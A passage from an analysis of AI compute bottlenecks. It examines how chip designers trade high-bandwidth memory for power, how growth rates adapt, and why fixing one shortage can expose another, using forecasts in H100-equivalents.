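Designers adapt more slowly, and their solutions to one constraint can tighten another. Deloitte gives the example of an inference chip for prefill that uses GDDR7, the memory in gaming graphics cards, instead of HBM. Each rack of these chips needs 370 kilowatts, almost three times the power density of the same supplier's training version. A forecaster who counted the HBM saved but not the extra electricity would overestimate the relief.

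Adaptation also changes the growth rates. Memory bandwidth per chip, for example, has grown faster than its long-run trend since AI made it valuable. Compute per watt could also grow faster if power became scarce. If a power shortage from 2028 raised its yearly gain from 1.4× to 1.57×, the 2030 figure in the exponential power column would be about 1,470 million H100-equivalents instead of 1,167 million. Power would still be the limit, but the world would have about a quarter more compute.

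How long a limit lasts depends on how quickly people can respond to it. Software changes take weeks or months, while a transmission line takes about ten years. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, calls the compute crunch of early 2026 transitory because new data centres are coming, models keep getting cheaper to run, and the surge in demand came mainly from software development. This is a good reason to expect any one shortage to pass, but a weaker reason to expect shortages to end, because relieving one often exposes the next and the slow responses are mostly those that expand electricity supply.

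New supply of one input can also arrive after another input has become the limit. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns that today's memory shortage could lead to overcapacity. In the exponential example, memory could support 313 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028, but there would be power for only 265 million. Memory makers would then be opening plants to supply chips that had no power, and HBM prices could fall while data centres were still waiting for electricity.
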